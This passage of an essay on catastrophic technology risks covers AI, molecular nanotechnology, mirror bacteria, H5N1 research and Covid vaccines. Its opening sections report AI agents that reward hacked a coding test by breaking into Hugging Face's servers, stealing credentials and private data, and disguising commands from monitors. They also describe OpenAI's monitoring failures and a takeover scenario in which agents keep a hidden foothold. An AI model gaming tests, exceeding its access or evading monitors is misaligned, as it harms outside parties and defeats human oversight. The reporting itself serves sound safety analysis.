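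The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data, and obtained passwords and other credentials. They copied some private test data to a public page. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Over the following week, agents also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected.

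The agents were trying to cheat on the test. No person told them to attack Hugging Face, and neither the investigators nor OpenAI found that they were trying to hurt it. Researchers call this kind of cheating *reward hacking*, earning a high score in a way that the designers didn't intend. In an OpenAI example from about a decade ago, a program playing a boat-racing game circled to collect the same targets over and over without finishing the race.

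Many of the agents had an impossible task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22 percent) of the test's 898 problems, yet these made up 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right code for any problem. But they had read a published description of the test and expected the scoring program to check how they had got the code, so they kept looking for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

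OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues think that most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the scoring worked. The difference affects how OpenAI should design its next test, but in both accounts the agents used another company's computers to try to get a better score. This is close to what Yudkowsky described, though these systems are far from superintelligent.

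The agents' written reasoning also shows that some of them recognized the problem. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped, then continued after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others left the board because the activity was, as one put it, "clearly unethical", and a few deliberately disrupted the transfer of private data. Hundreds of other agents carried on without these defectors, whereas Pinker expects defectors to ruin complicated plots.

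The formula for small-group risk assumes that people act independently, which describes these agents poorly. They were copies of a few models with the same training, and one agent's discovery was available to hundreds of others within hours. If a company starts 20,000 agents from a model with a bad tendency, a large share of them may show it at once.

### How OpenAI missed it, and what it changed

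Agents had begun leaving messages for one another on 12 May, during training. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity late that month, but the leaders who dealt with a related computer failure in early July did not understand what it meant. They repaired the system and restarted the tests. An alarm went off on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also entered other outside systems.

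OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also says that the instructions and software around its public products can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems in this test. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the monitoring may work less well against a different attack.

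The company took the main model out of use and paused part of its training of new models. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

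The outside investigation was limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. The investigators spent six days on site, could not run the main model themselves, and had so much text to read that they relied on AI to analyse it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did much of that analysis. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. Commenters on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that such an inquiry should not be called independent.

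Wijk and colleagues say they noted anything important to their conclusions that OpenAI removed, and they accepted no payment beyond free use of its models. The numbers of agents and messages are probably about right, because they come from records the researchers examined directly. Their account of what the agents were trying to do is less certain, because about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained commands that agents had disguised.

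The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had disclosed incidents similar to the breach and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

All this happened during authorized work at a large company, so it is the AI equivalent of a laboratory leak and supports those who fear large institutions. But OpenAI expects open-weight models to reach comparable abilities soon, and AISI's figure for how far these models lag would put that between November 2026 and February 2027. A small group could then cause such an incident by accident, without OpenAI's security staff to stop it.

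### How far this is from a global catastrophe

The extortion, the espionage campaign and the breach of Hugging Face are not known to have killed anyone. Bostrom and Ćirković's examples of a global catastrophe start at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses. The most expensive cyberattack on record, NotPetya in 2017, cost about $10 billion by the White House's estimate, a thousandth of that $10 trillion. The American and British governments blamed the attack on the Russian military, not on a small group.

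Even OpenAI's framework addresses smaller disasters. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is less than a tenth of $10 trillion. A model rated Critical might enable a terrible attack that still fell well short of a global catastrophe.

An attack on computers would probably have to set off something else to kill millions of people. Clarke and Whittlestone mention that hackers could disable a country's control over its nuclear weapons, which might tempt a government to strike first. Long power and water outages across several countries could also kill a great many people. The events of 2025 and 2026 make such break-ins more likely, but nobody in these cases controlled a power grid or came near a nuclear weapon.

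Loss of control over AI is the other possibility. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the breach feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She imagines agents that keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company, recruit the more capable models that follow, and gain control as the company and then governments come to depend on them.

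The percentage is an impression, and nobody knows how far there is left to go. These agents aimed only to pass a test, made little effort to hide from people, and got in one another's way. One reader asked how a takeover would happen and doubted that most of the possible methods would be available within six months. Cotra's more specific claim is easier to check. She expects that the best agents will probably be able to establish a hidden foothold of this kind within six months of her essay, by about the end of February 2027.

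## Whether self-replicating nanotechnology still belongs in the comparison

Nobody has built the self-replicating machines Joy feared, so there is no record of attacks or accidents involving them, as there is for biology and AI. Whether nanotechnology still belongs in the comparison depends on what such machines could physically do and who could build them.

### Molecular manufacturing and grey goo

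Chemists usually mix their ingredients and let the molecules collide at random. Drexler proposed machines that would build solid objects to a plan by holding reactive molecules and pressing them together at chosen points. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2015) uses the newer name "atomically precise manufacturing" in its notes of a conversation with him.

One such machine would be far too slow to be useful. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, so a machine that placed a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to build it. In 1986, Drexler proposed having the machines copy themselves first. Sixty doublings turn one machine into a billion billion, which together could build the gram in under a second.

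The same arithmetic led to the fear of "grey goo". Drexler warned that a tough replicator able to eat almost anything could spread like pollen and reduce all life to dust within days. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, about a swarm of nanomachines, brought the fear to a wide audience. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, a law journal article, lists Prince Charles among the public figures who worried about it.

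### How fast grey goo could spread

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), which appeared soon after Joy's essay, calculates how quickly self-replicating nanomachines could consume all living things. Freitas worked for Zyvex, a nanotechnology company. He assumed the machines would feed on living matter because it supplies both carbon and energy, while ordinary rock has little of either.

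He estimated that the simplest machine would have about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. If nothing slowed the machines, their total mass after a time t would be

M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ),

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine and τ is the copying time. Living things contain enough carbon for about 7 × 10^32 machines, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 76. The whole process would therefore take 76 copying times, or about two hours.

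Self-replicating machines released in a single accident would need about a month to spread around the world on the wind. Waiting for enough sulphur could also make copying up to 41 times slower, because existing designs need much more of it than living things contain.

Heat is the tightest limit. Machines give off waste heat as they work, and the Earth can shed extra heat only by getting warmer. If E is the energy released during the last doubling, S is the heat arriving from the sun, and R(T) is the heat the Earth radiates at temperature T, the last doubling takes at least

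E / (R(T) − S).

R rises with the fourth power of the absolute temperature, so faster copying makes the planet hotter. Freitas calculated this for machines that waste 100 megajoules for each kilogram they build, which he thought realistic, and for machines a thousand times as efficient.

| Average temperature of the Earth's surface | Last doubling, wasteful machines | Last doubling, highly efficient machines |
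|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (4 °C of warming in his model) | About 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47 °C | 7 weeks | 1 hour |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas thought scientists would immediately notice 4 °C of warming, leaving them about 20 months to respond. By his own formula, the machines' last doubling alone would take that long, and the earlier doublings together would take about as long again. Machines that heated the Earth to 27 °C would have to slow down after converting only 0.001 percent of living matter, with seven months remaining.

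Machines that copied themselves slowly enough to produce no obvious warming would need many years to destroy all living matter, and plants would grow back in the meantime. The machines would have to destroy between 0.4 and 10 percent of it each year just to outpace the regrowth.

The reassurance depends heavily on the energy figure. Living things use about 38 megajoules to fix each kilogram of carbon, so 100 megajoules per kilogram is a reasonable guess for early machines. But Drexler had calculated that 0.1 might be possible in theory, and machines that efficient would leave hours of warning instead of months. Freitas replied that no known design came near that figure, and that a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would probably be relatively inefficient.

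He also thought grey goo was very unlikely to arise by accident, because somebody would have to spend a long time designing a machine that could find food, digest it and copy itself outdoors. If he is right, only a large and patient organization could develop grey goo as a weapon, so it is a poor example of what a lone attacker might do.

Freitas still wanted an immediate moratorium on building free-roaming artificial replicators, infrared satellites to look for hot spots, and research on defences. Joy had already objected to a protective shield of nanomachines because the shield itself might attack living things. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, answered that trying to block the research would mostly hold back the responsible groups who would build the defences.

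Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to an internet mailing list, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a vague debate but had several concerns about the paper. A follow-up, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, makes the more damaging objection that armies would use the technology to build better fighter jets and large numbers of nuclear weapons long before anyone could attack the biosphere with replicators. Even if Freitas is right in every detail, the technology could still lead to a terrible war.

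### Factories, weapons and arms races

Drexler later gave up the idea that useful machines had to move around freely. In "Safe exponential manufacturing", a 2004 paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*, he and Chris Phoenix described a factory small enough to fit on a desk. It would take in prepared chemicals, follow instructions from a computer, and make parts that stayed fixed in place. One factory could still make another, so production could grow as fast as with free-moving machines, but no part of the factory could survive or multiply outdoors.

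Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody could deliberately build a free-roaming replicator, but thought it would be difficult and of little use to anyone. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of runaway machines had distracted people from strategic competition between countries.

Phoenix and Mike Treder developed that concern in their chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 volume. A country with desktop factories could test a new weapon quickly and produce it cheaply in enormous numbers. Rivals can watch the large plants that nuclear programmes need, but they would struggle to count small factories or guess what those factories had made, so each government would have more reason to strike first.

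A small lead could also become decisive. Suppose, for illustration, that each factory makes a copy of itself every day. A country that started ten days before its rival would have about 1,000 times as many factories while both kept growing. In practice, limited supplies of chemicals and energy would slow both countries, but the leader might have used its advantage by then.

This is mainly an argument about states. Small groups would become dangerous later, if ordinary people could buy such factories. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix and Treder founded, suggested that any factory sold should be able to make only approved products. This would create a control point, which the technology now lacks, but it would not restrain the government or company that built the first factory.

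### The dispute over feasibility

Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American* that the machines were impossible, for two reasons. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to control every atom around the reaction site, and there isn't room for that many "fingers" because the fingers are made of atoms too. Many atoms would also stick to the fingers, and the machine couldn't release them. Drexler (2001) argued in the same issue, in *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*, that the machines were possible.

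In letters published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed using fingers to handle single atoms. He noted that ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in cells, bring reactive molecules together in the right order without fingers. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes need water, which rules out many of the hard materials Drexler wanted to use. Drexler said his machines would work without water, by holding molecules in position. Smalley doubted that simply pushing two molecules together would reliably produce the desired reaction.

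Drexler had the stronger argument on Smalley's "fingers" objection, because the ribosome proves that some kind of molecular manufacturing works. But the ribosome makes soft protein chains in water, so it doesn't show that a machine could build diamond in a vacuum. Neither Drexler nor Smalley could point to an experiment that settled this.

The US National Research Council reviewed the question for Congress in *A Matter of Size* (2006). Its committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of molecular manufacturing systems, and that nobody knew the best way to build them. It didn't call the technology impossible, and it recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations. Freitas's months of warning also depend on efficiency, so the committee's doubts apply to his reassurance as well as to Drexler's hopes.

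### What exists in 2026

The most direct way to build with atoms is to push them around with the very fine tip of a microscope. IBM researchers did this in 1989 to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Scientists can now also make or break some individual chemical bonds this way, but nobody has used the method to build a working machine that makes other machines.

DNA has proved a more practical building material. Its strands pair predictably, so a designer can choose sequences that fold into a planned shape. *Molecular Manufacturing*, an article in an undergraduate journal, describes early results, including a cube and a two-legged strand that walks along larger molecules. Later teams built boxes that open on a signal and arms that turn in an electric field.

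In 2017 Xiaojin He, Nadrian Seeman and colleagues reported small DNA rafts that copy themselves, producing more than seven million copies of a starting pattern in 24 cycles. The researchers had to supply the building blocks and drive each cycle with temperature changes and ultraviolet light. The rafts can't obtain building blocks on their own, so one that escaped would fall apart. This supports Phoenix and Drexler's claim that a system can copy itself without being able to replicate out of control.

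Protein design has advanced faster, largely because of AI. Drexler suggested in 1981 that designed proteins could be the first step towards molecular machines. In 2024 the Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape. Researchers now use AI to design proteins that don't exist in nature, including some enzymes.

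In his 2008 chapter on AI, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that solved protein folding and soon afterwards used proteins to make its first nanomachines. AlphaFold had largely solved the prediction part of that problem by 2020, and no such machines have followed. This is weak evidence against him, because he was describing a far more capable system than AlphaFold, but it does show that building nanomachines this way involves more than one hard step.

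AI may also help less with Drexler's machines than it has with proteins. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over decades. No comparable collection exists for machines made of diamond, because there are none to measure. An AI system could run simulations instead, but somebody would still have to check them in a laboratory. Progress could speed up suddenly once the first crude tools can make better ones, as Treder and Phoenix argue, but nobody has yet made those first tools.

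Nanomaterials already on sale raise a different problem, because some may be toxic. In 2008 researchers found that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like damage in mice, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency later classed one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic. Factory workers have good reason to want protection from such dust. But the particles don't copy themselves, so the harm is limited by how much a factory produces and how many people are exposed. Regulators can handle them like other toxic substances.

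### A nearer replicator

Freitas left living organisms out of his proposed moratorium because he thought existing safety rules already covered them. Since then, the most serious warning about a human-made replicator has come from biology.

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. *Mirror bacteria* would reverse this throughout. They could only come from a laboratory, because evolution would have to reverse every molecule at once to produce them. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* states that nobody has reported a mirror organism that reproduces.

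In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, titled *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They fear that immune systems, which recognize germs partly by the shape of their molecules, would barely respond to mirror bacteria. Most of the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might also fail to control mirror bacteria. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

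Such an outcome would meet every threshold for a global catastrophe and might be existential. Most of the group's members were sceptical of this conclusion at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

Freitas's reasons for optimism about grey goo don't apply to mirror bacteria. They would not need to convert the biosphere into copies of themselves to do immense harm, so they could do it without warming the planet or being detectable by infrared satellite. They would also need no new kind of engineering to survive outdoors, since ordinary bacteria already do.

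The usual safeguards would not be enough either. According to Hughes, nanotechnology engineers had proposed making their machines dependent on particular resources so that they couldn't spread. Biologists could do the same with mirror bacteria, but Adamala and colleagues think evolution or human error might defeat the precaution, and that someone else could remove it on purpose. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them across all the world's ecosystems.

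The warning's main weakness is that it rests on extrapolation. In The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, scientists who co-hosted a meeting on the subject acknowledge that some of the feared effects can't be confirmed unless someone creates the organism. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider also warned of a catastrophe that nobody could safely test. Physicists could reply that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years, but no similar natural record shows that mirror bacteria are harmless.

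Heeding the warning also means giving up very little. Mirror molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly. More than 20 approved drugs contain at least one right-handed amino acid, including etelcalcetide, which treats dialysis patients. But chemists can make these molecules without a living mirror cell, so Baum's great downside dilemma hardly arises, because the benefit is available without risking extinction.

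Estimates of how long governments have to act vary. Adamala and colleagues thought in 2024 that mirror life was at least a decade away and would require large investments. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) puts it ten to 30 years away. The Straits Times mentions two reasons it might come sooner. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, made from non-living parts, that could grow and divide for a few generations, though it was not a mirror cell. And Amodei has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI could considerably shorten the work.

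### The response to the warning

Adamala and colleagues asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and asked funders not to pay for it. They also suggested stopping production of a few key precursors and monitoring sales of some specialized ingredients, which would allow some control before mirror bacteria exist. They wanted research on useful mirror molecules to continue. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, makes the same distinction between individual molecules and anything that can copy itself.

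Scientists have so far supported the warning about mirror life more readily than they supported Joy's. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" mirror life is a very bad idea. Nearly 100 experts met in Paris to discuss what to do, and The Debrief describes a consensus there that self-regulation would not be enough.

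On 9 March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. A summary from United Nations University calls the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposes a global forum to define red lines. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further, joining calls for a worldwide moratorium.

The United States took the most concrete step. On 28 July, NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that the government would stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research, which is mainly work that makes germs more harmful. The policy, published by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR, 2026), includes the creation of mirror organisms in that category. Three days later, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) stated that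 governments had not yet set out policy responses, which was already out of date for the United States.

The American rule only withholds federal money. Congress would have to pass a law to stop all privately funded work, according to CITI Program, a research-training organization. This gap matters because private money paid for the horsepox synthesis. No binding worldwide ban exists either.

*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of a RAND strategy, reports RAND's argument that rules which adapt as a technology develops would provide little protection, because the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. RAND also urges the United States to work openly with China, because an effort limited to American allies could provoke the competition that everyone needs to avoid. The argument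 about adaptive rules is a serious objection to waiting for a breakthrough before adding a protocol to a framework treaty, but it applies less strongly to desktop factories, which would not spread by themselves.

Scientists still disagree about where research toward mirror cells should stop. The same research also produces new drugs and helps biologists understand how cells work. The Straits Times article suggests increasing scrutiny as projects begin to combine the abilities needed to make a mirror cell. This seems more workable than banning a single step now, because someone might find a way around the ban.

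### Which parts of the small-group argument fit

No form of nanotechnology in 2026 meets both of Joy's conditions, that a small group could make it and that it would then spread by itself.

| | Exists now | Would spread by itself outdoors | Within reach of a small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanomaterials | Yes | No | Yes |
| DNA machines | Yes, in laboratories | No | Yes, for trained specialists |
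| Molecular manufacturing | No | Only if someone designed it to | No |
| Mirror bacteria | No | Probably, if robust enough | No, but perhaps after others succeed |

No one has access to molecular manufacturing, so under the formula for small-group risk, the risk that a small group will misuse it this year is zero. The first working system would probably come from a government or a large company after years of expensive research. Until molecular factories became cheap and common, the main danger would be the arms race that Phoenix and Treder describe, which fits Kemp's concern about powerful institutions better than Joy's concern about lone attackers.

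Mirror bacteria could move from large institutions to small groups more quickly. Creating the first one would take major investment, but Adamala and colleagues warn that others could then copy the method. A living organism also reproduces without a factory, so one theft or accident might be enough. Joy was right to worry about human-made replicators, but the one that most needs attention now comes from bioengineering. Molecular manufacturing still deserves some monitoring, particularly of whether AI speeds it up, but it is less urgent than engineered organisms or AI systems that people already use.

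## How the technologies have served against other catastrophes

Joy's critics argued that giving up these technologies would deprive people of protection against other disasters. By 2026, people had tried to use the technologies for such protection often enough to test that argument. The table also includes stratospheric geoengineering. It belongs to none of the three fields, but it poses the same dilemma, and a few people are trying to start it on their own.

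| | Promise | Result by 2026 | New danger | Net cut in catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA vaccines | Fast protection against a new disease | First authorization in under 11 months, millions of lives saved together with other vaccines | Less time for safety tests | Yes, in one pandemic |
| H5N1 experiments | Early warning of a natural pandemic strain | A partial list of warning signs | Laboratory escape or misuse | Not shown |
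| Engineered algae | Fuel that adds little carbon to the air | No commercial fuel | Escape into the wild, probably minor | No |
| Stratospheric geoengineering | Rapid cooling | A few tiny private releases | Sudden warming if it stops | Not shown |
| AI for defence | Safer software, earlier warnings, new drugs | Many software repairs, some early drug candidates | The same models help attackers | Not shown |

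The last column applies Baum and Wilson's test of whether a technology lowers the total risk of global catastrophe, which is a higher standard than usefulness. Making a catastrophe less deadly counts as lowering the risk.

### Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines from Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna contain messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making one of the virus's proteins. The body's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognize it. Because mRNA breaks down quickly, the makers enclose it in lipid nanoparticles, droplets of fat roughly 100 nanometres across. The vaccines therefore combine bioengineering with nanotechnology, although these droplets have little in common with Drexler's machines.

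The main promise of mRNA was speed, since designers can start as soon as they have a virus's genetic sequence. Chinese scientists published the sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled on a design two days later. *Super-rapid race for saving lives by developing COVID-19 vaccines* dates the first human trial, in 45 healthy adults, to 16 March. Regulators authorized the first Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after the sequence appeared, and the slowest of those examined by CEPI (2022), a foundation that pays for vaccine development, took 706 days. According to GloPID-R's *The need for speed*, the previous record was four years.

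GloPID-R gives part of the credit to earlier research on other coronaviruses. This supports Hughes's expectation that research bans would hold back vaccines. But the most useful of that research examined the shape of a viral protein, so a ban only on making viruses more contagious would not have stopped it.

### How many lives the vaccines saved

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, modelled the epidemic in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. They adjusted the model until it reproduced the deaths that had occurred, then ran it again without vaccines. Using officially reported deaths, they estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. Because many countries record deaths poorly, they also made an estimate using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally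 expected. By that estimate, vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths, or 63 percent of those that would otherwise have occurred.

In 2025 John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues published a much lower estimate. HealthDay (2025) reports that they estimated the vaccines prevented about 2.5 million deaths up to October 2024, or between 1.4 and 4 million under other assumptions. Their estimate covers almost four years, a longer period than Watson and colleagues' estimate, so the gap is wider than it looks. They found that it took 5,400 doses to prevent one death, while Watson and colleagues' estimate works out at one death prevented for every 280 doses.

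Two differences in method explain only part of the gap between the estimates. Watson and colleagues count indirect protection, since vaccinated people infect fewer others, but they attribute 15.5 million of their 19.8 million averted deaths to direct protection of vaccinated people. They also use excess deaths, which raises the total, but their estimate from reported deaths is still almost six times Ioannidis's.

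Most of the disagreement seems to be about how many people would have caught the virus without a vaccine and how many of them would have died. In EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination* (2025), Ioannidis says that researchers in 2021 overestimated the vaccines' effectiveness, took too little account of how quickly protection faded, and had less credible figures for the infection's death rate. In Watson and colleagues' own checks, assuming a higher death rate raised the estimate of lives saved.

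In *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (2026), Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues defend the higher estimate. They point out that most of the rival studies use models that can't follow the virus from person to person, and rely on official death counts, which are known to be too low. These criticisms are fair, but the defence is not independent, because Barnsley and Watson also worked on the paper that produced the higher estimate.

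The higher estimate also rests on the unlikely assumption that, without vaccines, people would have mixed as much as they really did in 2021, when many governments were lifting restrictions because so many people had been vaccinated. With hospitals overflowing and no vaccine in sight, people would surely have stayed at home more. Watson and colleagues left this out because nobody could predict how people would have behaved. Their figure is best understood as the number of deaths that vaccines prevented while also letting ordinary life resume, and it probably overstates how many more people would have died without them.

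By Watson and colleagues' count of excess deaths, about 18 million people had died by December 2021 even with vaccines, well above the 10 million in Bostrom and Cirkovic's example of a global catastrophe. The vaccines came too late to prevent the catastrophe, but they made it less deadly. If Watson and colleagues are right, the vaccines prevented about as many deaths as a second catastrophe would have caused. Both estimates cover all Covid-19 vaccines, including some made by the older method of killing the virus, so mRNA vaccines account for only part of the benefit.

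The vaccines' benefits also far exceeded their cost. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that developing and delivering them cost $79.4 billion and returned between $60 and $809 per dollar, depending mainly on the value placed on a life. These returns rely on Watson and colleagues' higher estimate of lives saved. Dividing them by eight to match Ioannidis's estimate would still leave a return of roughly $7 to $100 per dollar.

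The vaccines themselves carried hardly any catastrophic risk. An mRNA vaccine can't spread from person to person, and its best-known serious side effect, inflammation of the heart, is rare. The danger could grow if governments insist on more speed, because a harmful vaccine that reached billions of people before anyone noticed the harm would itself be a disaster. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* sets the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Imperial College London's *Imperial modelling shows 100 Days Mission could have saved 8 million lives* supports this goal with a model by some of the same researchers. CEPI itself says the goal carries safety risks and that nobody should pursue it without the right safeguards.

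Watson and colleagues estimate that distributing COVID-19 vaccines more fairly, so that every country vaccinated 40 percent of its eligible population by the end of 2021, would have saved about 600,000 more lives. The ability to develop such vaccines is also not secure. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

### The bird flu experiments

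Baum and Wilson ask whether modern bioengineering could have prevented the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed about 50 million people. The scientists who made H5N1 spread between ferrets in 2011 hoped to help prevent the next influenza pandemic. If health officials knew which genetic changes made the virus more contagious, they could look for those changes in birds and farm animals and start work on a vaccine sooner. The results also showed that H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals, which sceptics had doubted.

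A real test came in 2024, when H5N1 was found in American dairy cattle. It infected about 70 people in the United States over the following year. Laboratories checked samples for worrying mutations, including some that the ferret work had helped to identify. But the virus had been spreading in cattle for months before anyone found it, and knowing which mutations to look for couldn't help until the cattle were tested. The virus might also become contagious among people through mutations that aren't on the list. Officials choose vaccine strains mainly from viruses already circulating in animals, which doesn't require making a new virus.

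Estimates of the accident risk differ by a factor of more than three million. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby put the chance that such work would start a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory per year. Multiplying by the possible death toll, they got between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths a year for each laboratory. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch experiments, replied that his own laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

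Lipsitch and Inglesby used accident records from American laboratories in general, some of which may have been less careful than Fouchier's. But his figure of 33 billion years is more than twice the age of the universe, and no human institution is that reliable. He reached it by multiplying the benefits of protective equipment, vaccination and quarantine, which makes little allowance for a mistake that defeats several of them at once. In 2019 a trainee's air hose came loose in the Wisconsin laboratory that had done the other H5N1 experiments, though nobody fell ill.

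A laboratory's work would have to prevent one pandemic like that of 1918 every 25,000 years to offset the deaths it risks causing, by Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, or one every 36 years by their highest.

In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisers, concerned about misuse, asked the two teams to leave out details that might help someone copy the work. They changed their minds after seeing revised papers, though six of the 18 who voted still opposed publishing Fouchier's in full. Both papers appeared in 2012. Few people have the skill to use them, but nobody can withdraw them if more people acquire it.

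American policy has gone back and forth ever since. Flu researchers stopped the work voluntarily in January 2012 and resumed a year later. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a review process, which later allowed H5N1 work to restart at both original laboratories. Only a handful of projects went through that review, partly because the agencies funding the research decided which ones to refer.

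In May 2025, just before a stricter policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy within 120 days. The new policy came in July 2026, almost 11 months late, and also covers mirror organisms. The president's order treats making a germ more transmissible as dangerous, so a repeat of the ferret experiments would be unlikely to get federal money now.

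Fifteen years later, nobody has shown that the experiments prevented an outbreak or sped up a vaccine, and no outbreak is known to have come from them. With so little evidence of benefit, the case for the research depends almost entirely on believing that the risk was tiny.

### Fuel from engineered algae

Baum and Wilson also hoped that bioengineering would help against climate change. Their main example was Synthetic Genomics, a company co-founded by the geneticist Craig Venter, which was engineering algae to turn carbon dioxide into fuel. They report a $600 million investment in the work from ExxonMobil. They thought the algae could remove greenhouse gases from the atmosphere, but burning the fuel would put the carbon back, so the fuel could at most replace ordinary oil.

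ExxonMobil said in 2009 that it might spend $600 million on research into making oil from algae if the work went well. By 2013 its chief executive thought success could be more than 25 years away. In 2017 ExxonMobil and its partner announced a strain of algae that produced twice as much oil, and a year later ExxonMobil said it hoped to be able to make 10,000 barrels a day by 2025, about 0.01% of the oil the world uses. ExxonMobil stopped funding the research at the end of 2022, after spending about $350 million, and its partner, by then called Viridos, laid off most of its staff.

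The danger was also small. Baum and Wilson mention that engineered microbes might crowd out natural ones or pass DNA to them, but they expect any damage to fall short of a global catastrophe. They also mention an untried proposal, which they call bizarre, to engineer people to be smaller or unable to eat meat so that they would pollute less. Lists of the catastrophes that a technology might prevent usually include several such ideas, most of which should count for very little until somebody makes them work.

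### Cooling the planet

Stratospheric geoengineering would cool the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It could almost certainly work, because the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about half a degree. It would also change rainfall, and it would do nothing about the carbon dioxide that is making the oceans more acidic.

Baum thinks global warming could become bad enough to make people consider it anyway. He worries about wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity. Above 35 °C on this scale, sweating no longer cools the body, and people without air conditioning die. In some scenarios, much of the world's land would sometimes exceed that limit. More recent experiments with healthy volunteers suggest the danger starts nearer 31 °C.

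The particles last only a few years, and somebody has to keep replacing them. If the spraying stopped, the temperature would rise quickly towards the level it would have reached without geoengineering, so everyone would have a strong reason to keep spraying. In *Double catastrophe* (2013), Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra imagine that a war or pandemic leaves nobody able to do so. The survivors, already struggling, would then face warming so rapid that farmers might not know which crops to plant, and in the worst case humanity could die out.

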